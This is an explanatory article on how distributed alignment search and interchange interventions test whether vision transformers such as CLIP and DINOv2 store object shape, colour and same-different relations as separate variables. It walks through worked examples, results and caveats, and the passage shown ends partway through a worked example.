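# Searching for object, attribute and relation variables inside vision transformers and CLIP

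## What are vision transformers, CLIP and object variables?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes one vector per patch through layers of attention. CLIP has an image encoder (often a vision transformer) and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Networks of this kind can learn to judge whether two objects in an image are the same, but they do so through a long series of calculations, none of which is labelled with a term such as "colour" or "shape".

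Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, ask whether some part of a network's internal state behaves as a variable for an object's colour, its shape, or the relation between two objects. One tool for testing this is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which part of an internal state to exchange between two images. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) applied DAS to vision transformers, including CLIP's, that judge whether two objects are the same.

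### From pixels to patch tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard network for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The same-different experiments use its ViT-B/16 model ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels) throughout. The model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector that also has 768 entries. The network adds a learned position vector to record where the patch lay in the image, and the sum is called a patch token. One further vector, the class token, belongs to no patch, and its final value serves as the summary of the whole image. In total, 197 vectors enter the first of twelve layers.

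Each layer updates every token twice (leaving out a normalisation step):

```
x ← x + Attention(x, all tokens)
x ← x + MLP(x)
```

In the attention step, twelve units called heads each compute a set of weights for every token. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to add to the token a weighted average of linearly transformed copies of all 197 tokens. If a token in one object puts most of its weight on the tokens of another, the head carries information from the second object to the first. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network) then processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between patches, so any comparison of objects in separate patches depends on it.

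Both updates add to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the token's residual stream, and at any depth it equals the initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) uses this fact to split CLIP's image vector into the direct contributions of individual layers. The residual stream is useful when searching for variables because a layer and a token, such as "layer 3, token 57", specify an exact place to read or alter the network's information. A drawback is that information an early layer adds can remain readable long after the last computation that used it.

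Objects in photographs do not line up with the patch grid. Lepori and colleagues therefore made artificial images in which each object lies inside one 32-pixel patch or exactly four 16- or 14-pixel patches, so they knew which tokens belonged to which object.

### What pretraining puts into the vectors

What the 768 numbers encode depends on how the model was trained, because the architecture doesn't fix it. The same-different studies compare vision transformers that were trained in quite different ways.

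The oldest training method is supervised classification on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one version with 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories and a larger one with 14 million images in 21,000. Training rewards the network for naming the category, such as "barn owl", but not for identifying anything else about the picture.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learns from captions instead of labels. It was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the internet. At each training step, the model converts a batch of N images and their N captions into vectors and computes the cosine similarity of all N × N combinations. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768,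 which gives more than a billion false pairs per step. An object's attribute matters to this objective only to the extent that it helps pick the right caption from the batch.

DINO is trained without labels or text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) gave different crops of the same ImageNet picture to two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student often has to match an output computed from most of the scene when its own input shows only a small part. In the last layer of the trained network, the class token's attention traces the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*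 (2025), a review, reports that segmentation masks made from attention have a Jaccard similarity to the true masks of 45.9 out of 100 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised ViT.

DINOv2, by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), adds a patch-level task in which some of the student's patches are masked and the student has to match the teacher's output for them. It also uses a larger dataset of 142 million images, which an automatic pipeline selected for their resemblance to curated collections. Oquab and colleagues avoided captions because, they argued, a caption only approximates what an image contains, and a model trained on captions may never learn fine visual detail.

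Finally, masked autoencoding (MAE) uses the image itself as the training target. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75 per cent of the patches, ran the encoder on only the remaining 49 of 196, and had a small decoder fill in the missing pixels. They discarded the decoder after pretraining.

These networks differ in both their training objective and the amount of data they were trained on. CLIP's training set is about 300 times the size of the smaller ImageNet set. If one network holds a variable that another lacks, researchers can't tell from the comparison alone whether the objective or the amount of data is responsible. To test a network on a new task, they usually fine-tune it by attaching a new output layer and continuing to train all the weights on a few thousand examples.

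### Why same-different judgement became the test case

Honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn to tell displays of two identical objects from displays of two different ones. The task proved surprisingly hard for image networks, as Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) recount in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. In 2011, Fleuret and colleagues published 23 visual problems based on relations between abstract shapes. Stabinger and colleagues tested convolutional networks on these problems in 2016. These networks, which process images through local filters and were then the standard design, largely failed, although the same designs classified photographs very well. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported similar difficulty in 2018. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that such networks could learn the relation for the shapes in their training data but then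 lose much of their accuracy on another family of shapes. Many tentatively concluded that the design lacked something needed for abstract relations.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image were the same or different. They built four sets of images, each showing two objects on a white background: closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. Each set used 1,600 distinct objects, 1,200 for training and the rest for validation and testing. They fine-tuned networks on 6,400 images from one set and tested them on unseen objects from all four. Vision transformers without pretraining stayed at chance on squiggles. CLIP's ViT-B/16 reached the following median accuracies, in per cent, over five training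 runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The most striking result is in the top row, where a network fine-tuned only on black squiggles judged photographs of objects almost perfectly. Tartaglini and colleagues also rendered 1,024 realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, varying the lighting and rotation so that even two "same" objects never matched pixel for pixel. The fine-tuned CLIP transformers still reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy without any training on such scenes.

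The same table shows some limits to this success. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes or photographs, the network performed at about chance on squiggles. One of the five runs behind the top row also generalised much worse than the other four. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that CLIP did best because of the size and variety of its pretraining data, or because its captions included phrases like "two of". Captions cannot be necessary, at least for simpler stimuli, because a fine-tuned DINOv2, which was pretrained without text, also scored at least 97 per cent in the later study by Lepori and colleagues.

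The older verdict on convolutional networks has also weakened. Gupta and colleagues trained small ones on ten same-different tasks, and ordinary training gave average accuracies near 50 per cent. They then used the same images for meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that brief training on a few examples improves its answers on others. A six-layer network became nearly perfect. When tested on a type of shape left out of its training, it scored about 95 per cent or better for all but three types. So some of the early failures came from the training procedure rather than the network's design.

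### What a right answer leaves open

High accuracy on new stimuli is good evidence that a network has learned something general, but weak evidence about what it computes. Tartaglini and colleagues illustrate this with a set of coloured shapes. Objects that are "different" in this set differ in colour, texture and shape all at once, so a network that compared only colours would make no mistakes. They then built test images in which pairs matched in some of these properties but not others. A ViT trained from scratch, with 91 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, mostly compared colours. It classified 86 per cent of pairs that matched only in colour as "same", compared with 16 per cent of pairs that differed only in colour. CLIP's ViT had 100 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, but classified 89 per cent of pairs that shared colour and texture but differed in shape as "same".

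Well-chosen images exposed the shortcut here, and one might hope that enough of them would settle every such question. They would not, because two algorithms can agree on all possible images. Take the discrimination task of Lepori and colleagues, where each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours and the right answer is "same" only if both properties match. One way to solve it is this:

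```
shape_1, colour_1 ← object_1
shape_2, colour_2 ← object_2
same_shape  ← (shape_1 = shape_2)
same_colour ← (colour_1 = colour_2)
answer ← "same" if same_shape and same_colour, else "different"
```

Another program assigns each object to one of 16 × 16 = 256 kinds, without recording shape or colour separately, and checks whether the two objects are of the same kind. The two programs give the same answer for every picture.

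Each hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a small program with named variables proposed as a description of what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of others. Behaviour alone supports only a model with two variables, an input that causes an output. The hypotheses of interest are about the variables between the input and the output.

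Some of those intermediate variables are attribute variables, which hold one property of one object, as `colour_1` does. Relation variables, such as `same_shape`, hold the result of a comparison. Object variables stand for a whole object, like the kind number in the rival program. Relation variables matter most in relational match-to-sample (RMTS), the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, because the natural program computes "same" or "different" for each pair and then compares the results. Attribute binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object, which the program above does with subscripts. A network without it could detect red, blue, cube and ball but not distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball.

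### Reading a property and changing it

The obvious way to look inside a network is with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal vectors. If a probe recovers an object's colour from its patch tokens on new images, the tokens contain the colour in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Suppose a token held two numbers, one for shape (+1 for square, −1 for circle) and one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and all later layers used only the shape number. A colour probe would score 100 per cent, but swapping red for blue would not change what those layers compute.

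Real networks offer similar cases. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes on the image vectors of CLIP's ViT-B/16 before any fine-tuning, and the probes made same-different judgements with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the stimuli. Sameness could be recovered even though nobody had trained the network to judge it, but this is little evidence of whether CLIP relies on sameness to match captions. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on RMTS and found that a probe could read each pair's relation from layer 5 onwards. Pushing the tokens along the probe's directions reliably flipped that relation only at layer 5, even though the probe could still read it in deeper layers.

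To learn what a network uses, one has to change its internal state and observe the output. An interchange intervention runs the network on one image, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another image, the source. Suppose the base shows a red square and a blue square, and the source has a red circle in the second position. If the network represents colour separately from shape, transferring only the part that holds the second object's colour should make it answer "same", as if it had two red squares. If the network has only an indivisible code for each kind of object, colour can't be transferred alone. Transferring the whole code would bring the circle along with the red, and the answer would stay "different". The intervention can therefore distinguish two programs that give the same answers to ordinary images.

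Geiger and colleagues score a proposed model by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the model predicts. When the base and source are the same image, this is ordinary accuracy. They demonstrate the measure on a small network for an RMTS-style task. They set its weights by hand so that four known neurons encode the relation within one pair and four others encode the relation within the other pair. Every intervention on those neurons has the effect that the proposed model predicts. In a network that learned the task from examples, inspecting the weights doesn't indicate whether such variables exist, and they may be encoded along directions that involve many neurons.

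## How does distributed alignment search find a variable?

To exchange an object's colour between two images, a researcher first has to know where the network stores it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) treats finding that location as an optimisation problem. The researcher supplies a high-level causal model and many pairs of inputs, and DAS searches for directions in the network's activations along which exchanging values between inputs has the effects that the causal model predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on a small feed-forward network and a language model.

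### One exchange, step by step

The search starts from a hypothesis, here that the network holds the variable `colour_1` from the program for the discrimination task.

The researcher then picks a layer and one or more tokens to search. Where an object fills four patches, Lepori and colleagues trained one exchange and applied it to all four. During training they also shuffled the source object's patches, so that the top-right patch of the base object could receive information from the bottom-left patch of the source object. This works only if every patch encodes the whole object's colour. At test time, each patch received information from the patch in the same position on the source object. They ran a separate search at every layer.

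To look for colour, Lepori and colleagues took a base image whose two objects differ only in colour, and made a source image containing an object in the second object's colour. If `colour_1` takes its value from that source object, both comparisons in the program succeed and its output changes from "different" to "same". The right answer for the source image is also "different", so copying only that answer into the base would not produce "same". In other pairs, the base and source each show two identical objects, but the colour differs between the images, so replacing one base object's colour with the source's should change the output from "same" to "different".

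The network now processes the source image, and the researcher stores its state at the chosen location, h_s. It then processes the base image up to the same location, where it has the state h_b. The researcher replaces h_b with

```
h' = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)
```

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the state has d entries, P is a matrix with d rows and k columns. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and they span the subspace to be exchanged. The product Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) gives k numbers, the differences between source and base along those k directions, and multiplying by P turns them back into a vector with d entries. The new state therefore equals the source's along the k chosen directions and the base's along the other d − k. With k = d, the formula reduces to whole-state patching.

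Geiger and colleagues get the same result by rotating both states with a d × d matrix, swapping k of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in a language model, uses the narrower d × k matrix directly.

Finally, the researcher compares the network's output with the program's. One agreement means little, so the comparison runs over many pairs.

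### An example with two neurons

Suppose a state consists of the activations of two neurons, with colour along (1, 1)/√2 and shape along (1, −1)/√2. Ignoring the factor of 1/√2, colour is the sum of the two activations and shape is the first minus the second. The base object has the state (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2. The source object has the state (1, 5), with sum 6 and difference −4.

To exchange colour, P is the single column (1, 1)/√2:

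```
h_s − h_b          = (1, 5) − (3, 1)     = (−2, 4)
Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)     = (−2 + 4)/√2         = √2
P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)   = √2 · (1, 1)/√2      = (1, 1)
h'                 = (3, 1) + (1, 1)     = (4, 2)
```

The new state has sum 6, which is the source's colour, and difference 2, which is still the base's shape.

Copying only the first neuron gives (1, 1). The sum is now 2, a colour neither object had, and the difference falls to 0, so the shape changes too. Copying only the second neuron gives (3, 5), which also changes both properties. Copying both neurons gives the source state, including its shape. No selection of neurons changes only the colour, even though this network keeps colour and shape perfectly separate.

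### Learning the direction

In a real network nobody knows the colour direction beforehand. DAS learns P by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

```
L(P) = − Σ log p(y* | base image, with h' in place of h_b)
```

The sum runs over the training pairs. For each pair, y* is the output that the causal model predicts after the exchange, and p is the probability that the network assigns to it. The gradient passes back through the layers above the chosen location, but the network's weights stay frozen and only P changes. (Training the weights on such a loss would create a variable instead of finding one.)

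In the two-neuron example, suppose the second object in the base image has the state (4, 2), so that it shares the first object's shape but not its colour. Suppose also that the later layers output "same" with probability exp(−D²), where D is the distance between the two objects' states. Before any exchange, D² is 2 and the probability is 0.14, so the network outputs "different". After a colour exchange, it should output "same". If the search tries a direction at an angle θ to the first neuron's axis, so that P = (cos θ, sin θ), the loss is 20 sin²(θ − 45°).

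| Angle θ | State after the exchange | Loss | Probability of "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first neuron) | (1, 1) | 10 | below 0.001 |
| 30° | (3.23, 1.13) | 1.34 | 0.26 |
| 40° | (3.80, 1.67) | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 45° (colour) | (4, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 90° (second neuron) | (3, 5) | 10 | below 0.001 |
| 135° (shape) | (0, 4) | 20 | below 0.001 |

Following the slope of the loss leads to 45° from almost any starting angle. The answer would be a poor guide because it flips to "same" only within about 11 degrees of the right direction, and further away it doesn't show which way to turn.

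One pair is enough here because there are only two dimensions. A token in ViT-B has 768 dimensions, and many directions would work for any single pair because only the output has to match. Lepori and colleagues used 2,000 pairs and went through them 20 times.

Once training ends, the researcher scores the learned subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the causal model's. Lepori and colleagues computed it on pairs built from held-out test images. How good a score is depends on the pairs. The causal model's answer changes in all of their discrimination pairs, so an exchange with no effect scores 0. An exchange that always produced "different" would score 50 per cent if that were the correct answer for half the pairs.

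In other designs, an exchange that leaves the network's answer unchanged often still gives the answer the causal model predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay between two bounds. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, accuracy was still about 50 per cent for some causal models and 60 per cent for others, because the causal models differ in how often they predict a changed answer. The score can also rarely exceed the network's ordinary accuracy by much, which was 85 per cent for Alpaca on this task. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), another study of language models, therefore reports the learned subspace's result only as a margin over the results of simpler exchanges, including that of a random subspace.

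### What DAS added to searches over neurons

Before DAS, researchers looked for variables by testing sets of neurons. A state with 768 neurons has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, or about 10²³¹, so they could test only a small, hand-picked selection. Even a complete search could miss a variable that lies along a direction that mixes neurons, as the two-neuron example shows.

Swapping single neurons can miss a variable that the network does represent. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "A and B" without error but whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping one neuron gives outputs that contradict the obvious causal model. If the researcher first rotates the state back by 20 degrees, every swap gives the predicted output.

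They found the same thing in a three-layer network trained to solve a version of relational match-to-sample (RMTS) that uses random vectors in place of pictures. Their proposed causal model had one variable for each pair's relation. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00. The best result from testing blocks of neighbouring neurons was 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment to single neurons gave 0.73. These are scores on the pairs used for the search, and for DAS they are the best of three runs. Reporting the best run is defensible, since gradient descent can get stuck and a poor run may just be a failed search, but it makes the DAS scores look somewhat better than they would across all runs.

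DAS replaced trial and error with gradient descent, and neurons with arbitrary directions. Gradient descent can also select neurons, by learning a mask over the unrotated state, so comparing the two methods shows how much the rotation contributes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes this comparison on language models. In Gemma-2, the rotation clearly helped find one variable, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. DAS had an accuracy of 77 per cent averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for a learned mask over neurons and 44 per cent for whole-state patching.

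DAS isn't always needed. For the variable that holds the answer, patching the whole state reached 100 per cent in the best layer, compared with 97 for DAS. If a state holds little besides the variable, DAS has little to separate it from. A high score for a subspace is therefore more informative when patching the whole state scores lower.

### How many dimensions to exchange

Another choice is k, the number of columns in P. The exchange may miss part of the colour if k is too small, or also transfer some of the shape if k is too large. In the original form of DAS, the researcher sets k by hand and compares several values. Geiger and colleagues tried values of 1, 2 and 8 in their network with 16 neurons per layer and obtained accuracies of 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00, respectively.

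Lepori and colleagues needed about 250 GPU hours to run DAS over the layers of one vision transformer. Repeating that for every subspace size from 1 to 768 would take about 190,000 GPU hours. Researchers who test only a few sizes may miss the right one.

Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced for Alpaca, learns the size together with the rotation. It orders the rotated coordinates and places a movable boundary b among them, so that coordinates before the boundary come from the source and those after it from the base. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so the method begins with a soft one. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate, the source's share of coordinate i is roughly

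```
m_i = sigmoid((b − i) / β)
```

and the base supplies the remaining 1 − m_i. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β, the temperature, sets how gradual the transition is. With b = 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 takes 73 per cent of its value from the source and coordinate 4 takes 27 per cent. With β = 0.1, the shares are above 99.99 and below 0.01 per cent. Training lowers β step by step, and for the final evaluation the method rounds every share to 0 or 1. Later work still uses learned boundaries of this kind: *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fits the rotation and the size together in the same way.

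Lepori and colleagues gave every rotated coordinate its own mask value, so the selected coordinates need not be adjacent. This may make a good subspace easier to find, though it doesn't enlarge the set of possible subspaces, because a rotation can always make the relevant directions adjacent. They also added a sparsity penalty to the loss, equal to 0.001 times a measure of how many coordinates the mask selects. Without such a penalty, the loss would not favour dropping a coordinate that does no harm. As in Boundless DAS, the mask starts soft and ends binary.

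The number of selected directions depends on the weight of the penalty, and some of those directions may have no influence on later layers, so this number does not measure how many dimensions the network uses for colour.

### What a high score establishes

If a search for `colour_1` succeeds on nearly all new pairs and the test is sound, part of the state at that location plays the role that the causal model assigns to the variable. Replacing that part changes the outcome of the colour comparison but not the shape comparison. The test may not be sound, because an exchange can also produce the predicted outputs along a path that the network does not ordinarily use, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed for language models.

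Even a sound result depends on choices the researcher made before the search, such as where to look. Wu and colleagues searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, and Mueller and colleagues picked a few candidate tokens by hand for most of their tasks. A high score at one location does not rule out copies of the variable elsewhere, and it doesn't identify the attention heads or MLPs that computed the variable.

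Low scores are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried digit in two-digit addition. If the carry in 17 + 25 is replaced with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, a network that uses a carry variable should output 32 instead of 42. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 31 per cent in Gemma-2, which was chance level, and 54 per cent in Llama-3.1. These models may have no carry variable, or they may encode it non-linearly, in which case swapping a linear subspace cannot isolate it.

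Researchers also choose the causal model, and more than one can pass the test. Wu and colleagues tested four programs that all solve the price task perfectly. A program with one variable, for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, reached at least Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 per cent, as did a program with a variable for each bound. The other two, which used the midpoint of the interval or the interval as a whole, peaked at about 72 per cent. The test thus rejected two programs, but two others passed, and it did not cover programs that nobody had proposed.

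A successful variable may also be simpler than its name suggests. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words, such as "every taxi is a car". Searching inside this subspace, they could isolate the identity of one of the words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the network trained on pairs of vectors, the same check scored 0.51, about chance, so that network does seem to store "same" or "different" without the objects. This second search is at least as important as the first for any claim that a network represents a relation.

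The last choice is the range of inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy relative to a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher chooses. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show that the conclusion can depend on this choice. They trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C", where each condition is true half the time. At one early location, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by whether exchanges between them worked, the successes came mostly from cases in which A and B were not both true. These cases make up three quarters of all inputs, and in them the answer equals C, so a subspace that tracks only C looks the same as one that holds the answer. A researcher who tested only these cases would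 have seen a nearly perfect score and wrongly concluded that the subspace holds the final answer.

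## Do vision transformers store an object's shape and colour separately?

Lepori and colleagues could swap an object's colour without changing its shape, and vice versa, in the early layers of a fine-tuned CLIP transformer. DINOv2 gave much the same result. Networks pretrained on fewer images separated the two properties less clearly, although most solved the discrimination task almost as well.

### The images and the networks

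Each image in the discrimination task shows two objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, making 256 possible combinations. Half of the images are "same" and half are "different", and the training, validation and test sets contain 6,400 images each.

Lepori and colleagues varied the objects so that a network could not succeed by comparing pixels. They drew each pixel's colour at random from three normal distributions, one per colour channel. For red, the means are 233, 30 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10. Two red squares in the same image therefore differ in their pixel values. The objects also shift by a few pixels within their patches (an object about 28 pixels wide sits in a 32-pixel square), so the edges of two identical shapes fall in slightly different places.

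The 256 kinds allow 32,640 "different" pairs, and the 3,200 "different" training images can cover at most a tenth of them. But there are only 256 "same" pairs, so a network could memorise those and output "different" for everything else. This amounts to the program that gives each object a kind number without separating shape from colour. The test images show the same 256 kinds in new arrangements, so a high test score does not rule this program out.

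Images for relational match-to-sample (RMTS) show four objects from the same set, arranged in two pairs. The "display" pair is always in the top left corner, and the "sample" pair can be anywhere else. An image counts as "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, two red squares in the corner and two blue stars elsewhere make a "same" image. So do a red square and a red circle in the corner with a blue star and a green star elsewhere.

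Before searching CLIP's image encoder, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned it on one of the two tasks, going through the 6,400 training images 200 times, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They gave the same training to vision transformers with other kinds of pretraining and to one that started from random weights. The table shows their accuracy on the test images in per cent.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images (millions) | Discrimination | RMTS |
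|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet classification | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| Masked autoencoding (MAE) | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 50.1 |

Any variable the search finds is in a fine-tuned network, so fine-tuning may have created it or strengthened something already there. But all six networks received the same fine-tuning, so consistent differences between them probably come from their starting weights.

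### From a pair of images to a predicted answer

The image pairs for shape mirror those for colour, so the two objects in the base differ only in shape. Suppose the base shows a green cross and a green star, and the source shows a red star and a blue square. The exchange should replace the cross's shape with that of the red star.

| State of the network | First object | Second object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
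| Base | green cross | green star | different |
| Source | red star | blue square | different |
| Base with the source's shape | green star | green star | same |
| Base with the source's shape and colour | red star | green star | different |

The answer becomes "same" only if the exchange transfers the shape and leaves the colour behind.

The cases that should turn "same" into "different" are much easier, because almost any disturbance to one object, including transferring a whole object, would make the two unequal. Evidence that the properties are stored separately has to come from cases that should turn "different" into "same" and in which the source object also differs from the base object in the property that should not change.

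For RMTS, the source is a copy of the base image in which one object has a new colour or shape. The exchange moves this new value into an object of the other pair. In one example, a display object in the source is dark blue, and the exchange transfers that colour to one of two green sample objects in the base. If the sample objects matched before, they no longer do, and the answer for the whole image changes. A successful exchange also suggests that the network encodes colour the same way for display and sample objects, although they are in different parts of the image.

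### Why the patches were shuffled

Each of the four patches that an object fills shows its colour but only a quarter of its outline. Shuffling the source object's patches during training is therefore a much stricter test for shape than for colour. Attention must already have combined the four quarters for each token to hold the whole object's shape, but each token could hold the colour without any communication between patches.

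Lepori and colleagues ran 24 searches per network and task, one for each of two properties at each of twelve layers. Each search fitted a rotation with about 295,000 free parameters to only 2,000 pairs of images, so a good score on those pairs would mean little without a good score on held-out images.

The searches for shape and colour were independent, and the loss did not require the two subspaces to be perpendicular. In practical terms, "separate" therefore means that exchanging the contents of one subspace changes the network's output as if only one property had changed.

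### What the search found

In CLIP's ViT-B/16, exchanging shape and exchanging colour both succeeded in the first few layers, whichever task the model was fine-tuned on. From the sixth of the twelve layers onwards (layer 5, counting from 0), accuracy was at or below chance.

The success on shape is the more informative half of this result. The network receives each object as four fragments, but within a few layers each of the four tokens encodes the whole object's shape in a form that can be transferred to another object. An image network has no obvious need to do this, since it could compare two objects quarter by quarter without ever assembling a whole shape.

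The exchange probably fails from layer 5 because it comes too late, rather than because shape and colour merge there. Around this depth, each object's tokens attend strongly to those of the other, and once this comparison has begun, a new colour in an object's tokens can no longer affect it. The old colour may still be readable from the tokens. Scores below 50 per cent fit this explanation, since an exchange with no effect scores 0 on the discrimination pairs.

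On RMTS, the accuracy in the deeper layers stayed at around 50 per cent, which might look like partial success. Lepori and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The source image differs from the base in one edited object. If that object belonged to a matching pair, the edit breaks the match and reverses the right answer for the source image. An exchange that merely copied the source's answer would then produce the predicted output. The edited object always belongs to a matching pair when both pairs match (a quarter of the images), half the time when one pair matches (half of the images), and never when neither does:

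```
0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5
```

So a subspace that held only the final answer, and no information about colour or shape, would also score 50 per cent. Scores in the early layers have to be well above that to count as evidence that the model stores colour and shape separately.

### Taking the value from the wrong object

An exchange might succeed because the subspace holds some summary of the whole source image, rather than the colour or shape of one object in it. Lepori and colleagues checked this by taking the value from the other object in the source image. In the example with the green cross and the green star, the cross would receive the shape of the blue square instead of the red star's. This would put a green square beside a green star, so the answer should remain "different". If it changed to "same", the search would have found something other than the shape of a particular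 object.

When the wrong object was the source, the exchanges produced the originally predicted answer no more often than chance. Lepori and colleagues point out that this control can still appear to succeed when the answer should change from "same" to "different", because the source image then contains two identical objects, and the wrong one has the same colour and shape as the right one. The control can fail only when the answer should change from "different" to "same", and there they expected it to fail every time. The score would be at chance level if the control succeeded in all the cases of the first kind and failed in all the cases of the second.

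This result makes it hard to attribute the main finding to image-wide information. It also rules out the possibility that any disturbance in the learned subspace makes the network more likely to answer "same", which would have seriously weakened the cases that provide the evidence.

### Networks with other pretraining

Shape and colour were highly separate in DINOv2, as they were in CLIP. DINOv2 was pretrained without captions, so the separation does not depend on learning from phrases such as "red square". The separation was weaker in the networks pretrained with DINO, ImageNet classification or MAE, and in the network trained from scratch.

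Three of the networks with weaker separation are still good at the task. The MAE network was correct on 98 per cent of the discrimination images, only about one point fewer than CLIP, so high accuracy on familiar kinds of object evidently does not require cleanly separate variables. The network trained from scratch shows that fine-tuning on 6,400 images does not by itself produce the clear separation in CLIP, so pretraining contributed something to it.

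Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective, since the two networks pretrained on more than 100 million images did best. The comparison between DINO and DINOv2 favours this view, because both learn by matching a teacher's output and DINOv2 used about 110 times as many images. But DINOv2 also learns to predict the teacher's output for masked patches, which could help each patch token represent the object around it, so the question remains open.

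It is also unclear what the weaker networks do instead. They may assign each object a kind number, as in the rival program. They may encode shape and colour separately but non-linearly, which DAS would miss. Or they may keep different parts of the shape in different tokens, in which case shuffling the patches would hide from the search a shape variable that the network does use. The last seems plausible for MAE, which was pretrained to fill in the pixels of particular patches. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) found a related difference in the geometry of scenes, which DINOv2 held in a few dimensions and MAE spread over many more.

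### Measurements on newer encoders

Later studies have used frozen networks, without exchanges, to measure how newer image encoders arrange shape, colour and other properties. The largest, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), tested encoders from the CLIP family, SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss) and all three generations of DINO, including DINOv3. One of its image sets combines 3 shapes, 10 colours, 6 sizes, 10 orientations and 100 positions into 180,000 pictures, each showing a single object.

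Researchers averaged the image vectors of all pictures that share a value, such as red, to get a vector for that value. If the encoder keeps properties separate, each image's vector should be close to the sum of the vectors for its shape, colour, size and so on. They measured this with R², the share of the variation between images that these sums explain. They also computed the cosine between vectors of different properties, which is 0 if the vectors are perpendicular.

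A small example shows what these two measures detect. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and suppose an encoder represents an object as

```
(s, c, e·s·c)
```

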